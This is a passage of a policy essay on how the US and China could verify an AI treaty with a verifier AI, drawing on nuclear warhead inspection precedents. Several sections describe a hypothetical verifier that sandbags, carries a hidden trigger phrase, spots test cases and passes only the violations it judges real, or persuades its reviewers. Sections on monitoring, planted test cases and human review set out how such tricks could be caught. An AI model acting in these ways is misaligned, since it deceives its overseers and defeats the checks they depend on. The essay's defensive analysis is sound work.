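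- They adopt an existing open-weight model. Both can examine the weights, and outside researchers may already have found many of its faults. Developers rarely publish the training data, though, so neither side can check what went into it. The Chinese laboratory could also rehearse against its own copy.

The two states could also each supply part of the verifier. Helguero and Hammon's *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the hardware and built-in software used in warhead inspections come from separate sources. Similarly, an American model could run on Chinese chips, so that neither supplier would control the whole machine.

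### What warhead inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades, using ordinary electronics instead of AI. A warhead's radiation can show that it is genuine, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets of its design. The inspector must trust that the instrument is accurate, and the host, who owns the warhead, must trust that it leaks nothing. The American nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2017), calls the inspector's side of this authentication and the host's side certification.

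The usual solution is an information barrier, which *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes as a combination of equipment and procedures that takes in sensitive measurements and releases only an unclassified result, such as pass or fail. A verifier AI that reads secret code on an isolated computer and returns one of three answers is also behind an information barrier.

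The barrier that protects secrets can also hide cheating. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (Pitts, 2009) describes a switch, hidden from the inspector by the barrier, that lets the operator force a false result. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes a warning that someone who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can get a green light whenever they want. Even so, PNNL, an American national laboratory, considers it most likely that the host would supply the equipment for inspecting sensitive items.

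Real treaties have avoided the problem by measuring very little. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the host could then partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present. The host also stored it between uses. The equipment only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors checked that the counter responded to a known source, but did little to test its software for tampering.

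#### Joint trials

Norway and the United Kingdom began designing an information barrier together in 2007. It tested whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium was above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. They tried it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and then had to improve its accuracy. By 2015 it worked in the laboratory, but they still called it a research tool and expected difficulties using it in the field.

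They also held an exercise in 2010 in which Norwegian inspectors visited a British site. The hosts would not describe how the warhead container was made, and gave the inspectors no plans of the building. The inspectors could not tell whether the hosts could fool a radiation detector there, so they never settled on a way to use one. American officials could have the same trouble with a well-tested verifier if they knew too little about the Chinese cluster that feeds it data.

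The United States and the United Kingdom worked together from 2000 to 2015 and tested instruments on actual warheads. NNSA concluded that monitoring warheads is technically feasible, although in two of the trials no single instrument could confirm everything required. The two countries are allies with an agreement to share nuclear secrets, so an instrument that revealed too much would not have caused a security breach. China and the United States have no such agreement, so the same leak between them would be a breach.

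The closest precedent for rivals testing a shared verifier is AVNG, a system for measuring plutonium. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency helped with the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and a Russian weapons institute built it. *AVNG System Demonstration* describes two modes. In secure mode, the system measured potentially secret objects and showed only a red or green light. In open mode, it measured unclassified material and displayed everything its detectors recorded, so that inspectors could see whether it was working. Russian and American specialists watched both modes in June 2009.

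A verifier AI could also have an open mode, in which it examines harmless code and both governments read its full reasoning. But the mode would reveal to the AI that it was being tested, so an AI built to cheat could work perfectly in open mode and cheat only in secure mode.

Despite all this work, no information barrier had satisfied both host and inspector by 2019, according to Kütt and Glaser's *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. They attribute this to a lack of trust in the electronics.

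#### Ten copies, chosen at random

Both sides usually want to be the last to handle the equipment. The host wants to make a final check that it won't leak secrets, but the inspector then has to worry that the host tampered with it. To avoid this problem, *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, from Los Alamos, proposes that the two sides develop the system together and that the host certify several copies. The inspector would then pick one at random for the inspection and take at least one other home to examine.

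Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors randomly pick one to use and another to take home to Washington, where a laboratory examination always reveals tampering. China succeeds if they use a tampered copy and take home a clean one. If it tampers with all ten, it is certain to be caught. Its best option is to tamper with five, which gives it a 28 per cent chance of success. If the inspectors take four copies home, China does best by tampering with two, and its chance of success falls to 11 per cent.

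This would work well for the verifier's computers. The model's weights do not need it, because a hash can show that every copy is identical. But even a thorough examination of the weights may not reveal a fault that was there from the start.

### Checking that the approved model is the one running

If both governments have approved a model, they can record a hash of its weights and have the sealed hardware certify that it loaded the same file. But the same weights can behave differently in a different system, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls configuration drift. A developer might change the model's standing instructions, the tools it can use, the filters on its input and output, or the rules that send some questions to another model. If someone added "treat matching code as public software" to the verifier's instructions, its weights would still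 match the hash, so the approval has to cover the whole system.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving models a statistical signature, so auditors can tell from behaviour whether the model in use is the one they tested. Vavrek and colleagues developed a similar check for radiation detectors. The inspector feeds the untampered system a secret series of random inputs and settings and records the results. After the host has had the equipment, the inspector repeats the series and looks for differences. This tests the whole system at once, including parts that a hash of the analysis program would miss.

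In one of the two attacks in the study, the host knew when the inspection would take place. Hidden code duplicated 10 per cent of the radiation signals during that period, so that a weapon missing 10 per cent of its material would look complete. The inspector's random settings can include the system's clock, so the test may trigger this kind of code. The method detected both attacks, although they were fairly simple.

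The United States could record a verifier AI's answers to 1,000 secret cases before the Chinese inspection and repeat the cases afterwards. With identical settings, an AI's answers can match exactly, unlike detector readings, which vary because radiation is random. Repeating some cases before the inspection as well could catch tampering that later deletes itself. The test could still miss a hidden trigger. For example, if the verifier passed any code containing a certain 20-character phrase, random cases would almost never include that phrase. The test also can't reveal a fault that was there from the start, because it only checks whether the verifier has changed.

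### Freezing the verifier

The tests cover only the version of the verifier that was tested, so both governments have to keep it from changing afterward. Its weights should stay fixed, it should not carry what it learns in one inspection into the next, and nobody should be able to update it without approval from both sides.

The laboratories will keep changing while the verifier is frozen, so after two years it might not recognise a new training method or type of chip. A laboratory with a copy would also have had those two years to practise evading it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. The secretariat could similarly give each verifier an expiry date. Before replacing one, it could run the old and new versions on the same records and investigate every difference in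 their results.

The parties could make rehearsal harder by approving several verifiers and choosing one at random on the day of the inspection. A laboratory would then need a disguise that fooled them all. Such a disguise may exist, since different models often make the same mistakes, but it should be harder to find than one that fools a single verifier.

### What a simpler verifier would cost

Warhead specialists distrust electronics, so they have tried using simpler ones. Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped them all. Sabotage also seems unlikely, because the chip dates from the 1970s, before anyone had thought of such an inspection system. The old computer could still detect subtle differences between two radiation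 sources in two to three minutes.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues went further in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026) and removed the computer. Their device consists of about 500 parts, such as resistors and transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal. The device counts neutrons that arrive within agreed windows of time and shows the total on a row of lights. It could tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still plant a bad component, and that they have not worked out how to check the detector, cables and power supply around the device.

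The AI equivalent of the Apple IIe might be an open model released before treaty negotiations began, such as Llama 3.1 405B from 2024. Its makers probably did not train it to overlook divided runs, since the treaty did not exist yet. This makes sabotage unlikely, but the model could still have aims or blind spots that it picked up by accident. Another option is a small model that can do one job, such as comparing the code of two firms. It would probably be worse than a leading model at recognising tests or planning a deception.

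A weaker verifier would also miss more violations. In the earlier example, the verifier found 95 per cent of violations but had a 20 per cent chance of always reporting "clean", and a clean report lowered the chance of a violation from 10 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. Suppose a weaker verifier finds only 80 per cent of violations, with the same rate of false alarms and a 2 per cent chance of always reporting "clean".

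A clean report from the weak verifier would lower the chance to about 2.4 per cent, so the weak verifier is slightly more reassuring in this example. That would remain true until its detection rate fell below about 78 per cent. If it found only 60 per cent of violations, a clean report would leave a 4.5 per cent chance.

All of these numbers are invented, and how much skill a verifier loses will depend on the task. A 1970s processor can compare two radiation readings because that takes only simple arithmetic. Working out what several million lines of training code are meant to do is much harder, so a small model might miss most well-disguised violations. The two governments could use the simple verifier for narrow questions and keep a stronger one for questions the simple one cannot answer.

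### Looking inside the model

Engineers can check a 1970s processor against a diagram of what every transistor should do. They can also read all 405 billion of Llama's weights, but they have no diagram of what any weight should be.

Interpretability researchers could tell a copy of the verifier to overlook violations in practice cases. They could then record how its internal activity differs from when it reports honestly, and use a small program called a probe to look for the same pattern during a real inspection. But a model that hides a violation for its own reasons may not show the same activity as one told to hide it. The probe might also react to something innocent, such as code about deception.

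Fujimoto and Benz's doubts about interpretability may fade as the research matures, but interpretability also has a limit in principle. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a builder can hide behaviour in some kinds of model so that no practical inspection of the weights would find it. A suspicious pattern inside the verifier is therefore a good reason to test it further, but finding no such pattern is only weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

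### Testing with planted violations

The secretariat can also test the verifier by planting fake violations among real records. Pitts proposed a similar method, called challenge measurements, to expose a hidden switch in a warhead detector.

Suppose the secretariat plants 60 divided runs and the verifier finds them all. If it missed 5 per cent of such cases, the chance of a perfect score would be

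0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

If the verifier catches all 60 planted violations, the secretariat can be about 95 per cent confident that the verifier's miss rate is below 5 per cent. A single miss would raise that limit to just under 8 per cent. The result applies only to violations like the planted ones, so catching 60 divided runs doesn't show that the verifier would find hidden data centres.

A verifier that flagged everything would also get a perfect score, so the secretariat needs to include innocent cases. Sixty of them without a false alarm would put the false alarm rate below about 5 per cent. China has more to fear from false alarms about its laboratories, and the United States from misses. Kütt and Glaser (2014) discuss the same conflict in warhead inspections and suggest that the host and the inspector each choose a confidence level, which then determines how often to retest an object. Retesting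 helps there because radiation readings vary. A frozen AI will give the same answer every time if its input and settings are identical, so the secretariat would need new cases.

#### A perfect score from a dishonest verifier

These figures assume that the verifier treats planted and real violations alike. That assumption is risky because, in about half of one set of test samples, OpenAI's Astra mentioned that it might be in a test.

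Imagine a verifier that is usually honest but passes a violation when it is sure that the violation is real. Let r be the share of real violations that it recognises as real, and m its miss rate for the rest. Its true miss rate is

r + (1 − r) × m

If r is 20 per cent and m is 5 per cent, the true miss rate is 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 24 per cent. The verifier could still get all 60 tests right, because it never deliberately passed a violation that might be a plant. Running 3,000 more tests of the same kind would lower m to about 0.1 per cent, but the true miss rate could still be about 20 per cent.

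Planted violations that are harder to recognise would help far more. If nobody could tell them from real violations, the verifier would mistake 20 per cent of them for real ones and let those through too. Its chance of a perfect score in 60 tests would then be about one in 650,000. The number of tests needed depends on how often the verifier mistakes a planted violation for a real one.

| Share of plants that the verifier takes for real and passes | Plants needed for a 95% chance of at least one miss |
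|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 2% | about 150 |
| 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

Any planted violation the verifier misses raises its measured miss rate, so the secretariat would not have to work out whether the miss was deliberate. The test would fail, however, if the verifier could always tell planted violations from real ones, because it could then report every plant and still ignore real violations.

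#### Making plants look real

An edited log would probably make a poor planted violation. If someone copies part of one firm's code into another firm's files, the dates, writing style or power readings may not match. The most convincing plant would be a real run that two firms secretly share, with the testers' permission, using a few hundred chips each. The firms would submit whatever records the run produced, and the testers would ask the verifier the usual question of whether the firms are sharing a run.

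The secretariat could also make real cases look more like tests. It could remove names and dates from all records, use the same instructions every time, and never tell the verifier what will happen if it reports a violation. Wiping the verifier's memory between cases would stop it from learning what earlier tests looked like.

Planting many violations also makes real ones harder for the verifier to pick out. If the secretariat planted 50 a year and a real one occurred every five years, about 250 of every 251 violations the verifier saw would be plants. A verifier that wanted to avoid exposure would need very strong evidence before it treated any of them as real.

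#### Who may place them

China could plant fake violations in its own laboratories' records without revealing any secrets. But it might make them too easy to detect, or explain away a real violation by claiming that it was planted. If the verifier were also built in China, its builders might give it a way to recognise the fakes. American officials would struggle to create convincing fakes because they cannot see the records that the fakes have to match. If they could add files to those records, China would suspect them of inventing evidence.

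A small joint office might do better, perhaps with staff from a third country. Before each round of tests, it would list every planted violation and give both governments a hash of the list. The hash would keep the list secret for the time being and prevent anyone from changing it later. When the verifier reported a violation, the office would open any matching entry before any minister heard about the report. A violation that was not on the list would count as real, so China could not dismiss it as a test, and the United States could not present a test as a real violation.

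The office would need access to Chinese records, and its members would remember what they saw. The office could reduce this problem by working inside the isolated cluster and relying on staged runs, which require less knowledge of the laboratory's real code. China would still risk exposing secrets to a few more people in return for better evidence about the verifier.

### What a treaty-grade audit would demand

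Governments would also want to examine the company that built the verifier. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. They devised the levels for AI companies in general, but the top one is meant for purposes such as checking US-Chinese cooperation on AI safety.

| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
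|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with one system, mostly from outside | Any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and deeper access to the main systems | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to all models and constant monitoring | Compromised monitoring equipment, or collusion by several parties | Perhaps early 2027, if large investments began soon |
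| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that assume the company may be trying to deceive them | New evasion techniques that the best-funded designers had not foreseen | Perhaps late 2027, on the same condition |

At the first two levels, auditors largely assume the company is not actively deceiving them, but at AAL-4 they assume a rich and determined opponent will exploit any chance to cheat. So they need tamper-evident records across the company's computers and the right to inspect training data, weights and settings. Several separately chosen teams check the company using different tools and sources. Auditors visit at short notice, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. Other specialists attack the monitoring system to find its weaknesses.

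No company met this standard in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. The necessary methods are not ready. Money is probably not the main obstacle for governments, since the group estimates that continuous audits at the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. Outside tests of new models can also be much shorter than expected even at AAL-1. For example, Apollo had three days to test Astra.

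An AAL-4 audit would make it very hard for the verifier's builder to hide a secret training run, substitute another model or conceal bad test results. It would give the US and China a much better reason to trust each other's verifiers. But the auditors would still depend on the same planted violations and probes to learn what the model would do, because a company could answer all their questions truthfully without knowing whether its verifier would report a real divided run.

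## Which decisions should stay with people?

No audit can yet show whether a verifier AI would report a real divided run, so the United States and China have to decide how much to rely on its reports. Under their agreement, someone also has to visit data centres, interview staff, protect whistleblowers, declare breaches and choose a response. An AI could help with all of these tasks, but there is a different reason to keep a person in charge of each one.

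### Steps that need a person

A site visit produces evidence that doesn't pass through the AI verifier. If an American inspector walks through a Chinese data centre and counts the racks, a misaligned verifier cannot change her count. An AI could help plan her route, but she should choose part of it herself, because the verifier might otherwise steer her away from a hall that contains evidence of a violation.

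Interviews have the same weakness if the AI writes all the questions. The AI could compare the answers of fifty engineers much faster than a person could, but if it had deliberately ignored the link between the two firms, it would not suggest asking about that link.

Whistleblowers' reports should reach people before they reach the AI verifier. Otherwise the verifier could bury a former employee's account of a second project in an appendix, and some reports might be about the verifier itself. Whistleblowers also need protection from prosecution, and perhaps a new country to live in, which only a government can give them. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, lists whistleblower protections among the policies worth pursuing now, before any treaty exists.

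People should decide whether to declare a breach, because that means deciding how much doubt to accept. In the earlier example, an alarm from an honest verifier meant an 84 per cent chance of a violation. Reading more logs can't settle whether 84 per cent is enough for Washington to accuse China, a nuclear power, of cheating, or what to do if China denies it. Voters and legislators can also hold an official responsible for a bad decision. If the verifier could declare a breach by itself, a misaligned one could end the agreement.

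### How nuclear inspectors divide the work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, already uses software to gather evidence and people to judge it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency reaches a conclusion about each country roughly once a year by comparing the country's reports with what IAEA inspectors collect, and both with other information, such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. To go undetected, a false declaration therefore has to agree with evidence that the country does not control.

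The IAEA's software searches public sources twice a day. It tags each item with the country and facility concerned, and an AI ranks the items by likely relevance. The analyst responsible for each country then confirms or discards every item and corrects the tags. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides whether to declare a breach and can refer a country to the UN Security Council.

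The secretariat could copy this arrangement, but it works partly because analysts have so little to read. According to Krawec, they spend between five minutes and an hour a day on the database. They also see only what the software has found, so they can reject an irrelevant article in seconds but cannot tell when the software has missed a relevant one.

States have usually preferred to do their own inspecting in bilateral agreements. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines 99 verification mechanisms in past arms control agreements, using a database at Uppsala University. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95 per cent. In multilateral agreements they did so in 53 per cent, and an international body did the rest.

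Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

On this precedent, the United States and China would inspect each other's laboratories directly, without a joint secretariat. But international bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the database, which follow a suspicion, although they ran only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are in dispute. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and most come from multilateral treaties, where international bodies are common anyway. The figures also don't show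 which arrangement caught more cheating. Still, they suggest a reasonable compromise in which national inspectors make routine visits and the joint secretariat handles contested ones.

### Sending people into the laboratory

The main alternative to AI verifiers is to let human inspectors see almost everything. Choussat and Khoja (2026) call this whole-lab inspection in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. They work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and want the United States and China to slow AI development together.

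Each country would station inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments, so much of the work would be giving inspectors permission to read these records. Inspectors would also work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware. To look for hidden projects, they would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips each side had declared, then check satellite images and electricity use.

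Choussat and Khoja think this would be enough because a large training run leaves traces throughout a company. They compare hiding one to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. Inspectors could also judge what a project was for by looking at which skills the training data were meant to teach, which recomputation cannot do. Inspectors at the two Chinese firms could compare findings and might find the same engineers in both companies' messages. None of this requires a new invention, and Choussat and Khoja believe it could support many years of delay while other people develop better technology.

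#### Espionage

Choussat and Khoja accept that the inspectors would remember what they read, but argue that AI companies already keep secrets badly. Employees change jobs and publish research, foreign governments can bribe or threaten them, and hackers can get in through software or hardware. If a country tried to race ahead, its rival would soon learn its methods anyway.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the secrets are safe today, but it may not persuade the leading country. Theft may fail, and companies can make it harder, whereas whole-lab inspection would certainly reveal the leader's methods for as long as the agreement lasted. The trailing country would learn more from the exchange, so Washington and Beijing would probably disagree about whether it was fair.

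Military projects are harder still. In the LessWrong comments on *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one commenter objects that classified sites would stay closed because security agencies will not give up an advantage in an important technology. The reply is that large numbers of chips are hard to hide, and that refusing to show what they are doing would itself justify coercion, including sabotage, much as states have sometimes destroyed other states' nuclear enrichment sites. The threat of coercion may deter violations, but it also means that a refusal to protect an ordinary military secret could start the conflict the agreement was supposed to prevent.

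#### Research done by AIs

Inspectors can follow a laboratory's work as long as people do most of it. When AI agents do it, inspectors have far more to read and nobody to interview. During the Hugging Face incident, agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files in a few days. One person spending half a minute on each would need about 15 working weeks to read them all.

Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could have AI agents, either the company's own or trusted external ones, search the records for possible violations. The inspectors would then be relying on possibly misaligned AI, which is the problem that using humans was supposed to avoid. An inspector who relied on the Chinese laboratory's agents to find evidence against that laboratory would be worse off than one with a verifier AI that both governments had tested.

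A better answer is to limit the AI research itself. Inspectors could restrict how long agents work without supervision, stop them from starting training runs, and audit the jobs that use the most compute. If those limits held, people might be able to keep up. Whole-lab inspection therefore suits a slowdown better than it suits the US-China agreement in the running example, which lets each side do as much AI-run research as it likes if it declares its large runs.

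Good inspectors would also be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford to close the gap, since 200 inspectors at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year. But an inspector with a senior engineer's skills could leave for an AI company at any time, and would know a great deal about that company's competitors.

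### When a human signature adds little

A treaty could let AIs review the evidence but require an official to sign every finding. This requirement protects the agreement only if the official sometimes refuses to sign, and does so in the right cases.

People tend to rely too much on automated advice, which is called automation bias. It leads them to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the system did not flag. The second error is more dangerous in a treaty, because it leads officials to sign reports that miss violations.

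Wrong advice from an AI can greatly reduce even professionals' accuracy. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

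Suppose reviewers caught the verifier's wrong reports at the same rates as the radiologists caught wrong readings. In the earlier example, a clean report left a 2.6 per cent chance of a violation. Catching 45.5 per cent of the wrong reports would reduce that chance to about 1.5 per cent, while catching 19.8 per cent would reduce it only to 2.1 per cent. A mammogram is also much easier to check than several million log entries, because the radiologist can see the whole image.

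*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is more encouraging. Nine of the studies it collected showed automation bias and four did not. The bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and many of the studies that found it used online workers who had no reason to be careful.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups identified a military target, then received advice and could change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias, perhaps because of their training, although the experiment could not establish the cause. Answering before seeing the advice may also have reduced the bias in both groups.

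Kahn and colleagues also warn against trusting automated systems too little. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. A treaty official who had learned to distrust every verifier might likewise dismiss a correct alarm.

#### An AI that argues its case

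Officials may also want to question the verifier about its report, which gives it a chance to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. AIs shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, chose the topics and had paid time to prepare.

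The advantage seems to come from volume. The AIs wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI could use this persuasive ability on the people assigned to audit it.

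The participants were volunteers discussing public policy, and an official with a file of evidence should be harder to mislead. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among people who knew less (7.0 points). But an official deciding whether two firms share training code might know less about the code than the participants knew about British politics.

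### Reviewers who can disagree

The experiment suggests an easy precaution, which is for the secretariat to require a short report in a fixed format. This would remove any advantage an AI gets from length and speed. The verifier might state its finding, list up to ten files that support it and up to ten that count against it, and say which records it could not read. It could still choose misleading files, but it could not overwhelm the reviewers with long arguments.

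The people who judge the report should also never converse with the verifier. If they have a question, a colleague who takes no part in the decision could put it in writing, and the verifier could answer only by pointing to records. This prevents the verifier from arguing with them but does not eliminate automation bias. The radiologists in Dratsch's study did not converse with the AI either, and a simple suggestion still misled them.

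Reviewers therefore need to form their own view before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. For the two Chinese firms, a reviewer could look at a random sample of both firms' files, write down how likely she thinks a shared run is, and only then open the verifier's report. Her estimate would be rough, but if it differed greatly from the verifier's, the secretariat would know where to look again.

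She also needs the raw records and enough time to use them. *Trusting the Tool* notes that an AI's explanations can make people rely on it more, and that they help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An accusation that names two matching files is easy to check, but a report that finds no violations is not. Reviewers are therefore most likely to sign without thinking when the AI reports no violations, which is also when a sandbagging verifier would do the most damage. Similarly, in an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort.

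A very accurate verifier makes automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more of this bias with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. After two hundred correct reports, few officials would read the next one closely. The joint office that plants violations could also use them to test the reviewers, by occasionally sending them a report that wrongly clears a staged run. A reviewer who signed it would learn of the mistake before it mattered. The office would have to tell everyone beforehand that it runs these tests, and correct each false report before any minister saw it.

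### People with reasons to misread the evidence

Careful procedures help officials who want the right answer, but some officials may not want it. Critics of *AI 2040: Plan A* argue that all its monitoring still depends on someone's judgement, such as whether a gap in the chip count is an accounting error or a secret project. A regulator who approved the laboratory last year or a president who has just praised the treaty would prefer to find an accounting error, while a rival politician might prefer to find a secret project. The critics point out that in several of the plan's own failure scenarios, the monitoring works but the people responsible explain the warning away.

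Plan A gives both governments a strong incentive not to cheat, but that incentive does not help an official decide what an ambiguous reading means. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the new data centres that the other has built since the deal began, either with a kill switch or because the centres are in a third country. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute before that point. Nuclear deterrence has a clear signal, because radar can detect a missile launch. If the signal were instead a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that missiles might have been launched, the essay argues, governments would hesitate to put their economies at risk. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and thinks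 that letting nations handle disputes case by case would still be much better than no deal.

Friedman considers the threat of destruction itself dangerous, because during a false alarm each side might strike the other's data centres early for fear of losing its own. He also doubts that better monitoring would bring the two countries to an agreement, because they disagree about who should keep the technological lead. He would start with narrow obligations, concessions that either side can reverse, third parties to settle disputes, and notice periods for withdrawal.

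The best way to guard against biased readers is to have more people read the evidence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says that laboratories should publish basically everything about how they train their models, partly so that others can see unsafe practices. If a Chinese regulator explained away a warning, foreign governments, competing companies and outside researchers could read the same evidence without sharing the regulator's motives.

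That reply is strong for Plan A but much weaker for an agreement that keeps each laboratory's records secret, because only a few officials would ever see them. The two governments could recover part of the benefit by having an American panel and a Chinese panel each write an assessment of the evidence, with reasons, before seeing the other's. Both assessments would go on file, so an official who had dismissed a warning would have to defend his reasons if the violation came to light.

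### When the verifier comes under suspicion

Suppose the joint office stages ten shared runs a month to test the verifier. The verifier caught all 60 planted violations in its trials, but thirty days into the Chinese laboratory's 90-day run, it passes three of that month's ten staged runs.

#### Who raises the alarm

The agreement should settle this in advance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically avoided demanding formal challenge inspections when a violator had a powerful ally. For an AI treaty, they recommend automatic triggers based on unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make an accusation. Automatic triggers would also work for responding to a faulty verifier.

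The suspension threshold affects how often an acceptable verifier is suspended. If ten violations are planted each month, a verifier that misses 5 per cent of them would miss at least two in about 9 per cent of months, so a threshold of two misses would suspend it about once a year. A threshold of three would suspend it about once in seven years. In about 62 per cent of months, that higher threshold would still catch a verifier that had begun to miss 30 per cent of violations.

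#### What stops and what continues

The suspension should cover the verifier's judgements and leave everything else running.

| Work under the agreement | While the verifier is suspended |
|---|---|
| Clean reports | No longer count as evidence |
| Alarms | Officials treat them as tips and check the attached records |
| Chip counts, hashes, power readings and network taps | Continue as before |
| Recomputation of random samples | Continues, with a simple program comparing the results |
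| Reading code and logs | People read random samples inside the isolated cluster, and a different verifier may read the rest |
| Site visits and interviews | Increase, up to a number agreed beforehand |

People cannot read all the log entries themselves. At half a minute each, three million entries would take one person more than twelve working years. A random sample of 300 would take two and a half hours, and would probably include at least one bad entry if 1 per cent of them were visibly wrong. A divided run might not be visible in any single entry, so the inspectors should also compare files from different firms.

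The Chinese training run should probably continue. If every suspicion stopped a run, Washington could delay a Chinese model by casting doubt on the verifier. But the temporary checks must not be easier to evade than the verifier was, or a state that planned to cheat would gain by breaking the verifier. This is a good reason to agree on extra visits in advance.

#### Which old reports to reopen

How far back to reopen a faulty verifier's reports depends on the fault. If the verifier's answers to a set of secret test cases matched its original answers in March but not in June, somebody probably changed the system in between, and the reports since March should be reopened. If the answers still match, the fault may have been in the weights from the beginning. That would cast doubt on every clean report since the verifier was installed, and on reports by other verifiers developed from the same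 model.

Suppose there are 40 such reports, and each case began with a 10 per cent chance of a violation. Using the earlier figure of 2.6 per cent after a clean report, the secretariat would have expected about one hidden violation among the 40. If the verifier turns out to have reported "clean" whatever it found, its reports gave no information about violations, and the expected number returns to four.

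The secretariat should first reopen the cases where the clean report was the main evidence. If a run's power use, chip count and recomputed samples all matched the declaration, that evidence still supports it, but there was little evidence for clearing the two firms besides the clean report. The secretariat should also choose some cases at random, in case the verifier influenced which ones looked safe. If 4 of the 40 cases hide a violation, reopening 10 at random has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Reopening a case will reveal a violation only if the laboratory has kept the records and the new reader recognises the violation.

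#### Keeping a false alarm from becoming a crisis

Three missed tests are evidence about the verifier, not about China. The joint office should say so in a notice sent to both governments at the same time. If the same verifier inspects American laboratories, the suspension should apply there too, so that neither side gains from it or appears to be accused. The two governments would need a working incident channel for this.

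An American official who already feels deceived may take an unexplained gap in a reopened two-year-old log as proof of a violation. The agreement could require physical evidence or a second, independent set of records before anyone calls the gap a violation. It could also give China a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to explain the gap or offer a visit before either side makes it public. The period would have to be shorter for a run still in progress.

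Past treaties have tended to neglect the right to challenge a finding. *Who watches the watchers* reports a study of 128 agreements, which found that monitoring powers and compliance burdens grew nearly in step, while this right did not keep pace. A state that cannot contest a mistaken finding may leave the agreement instead.

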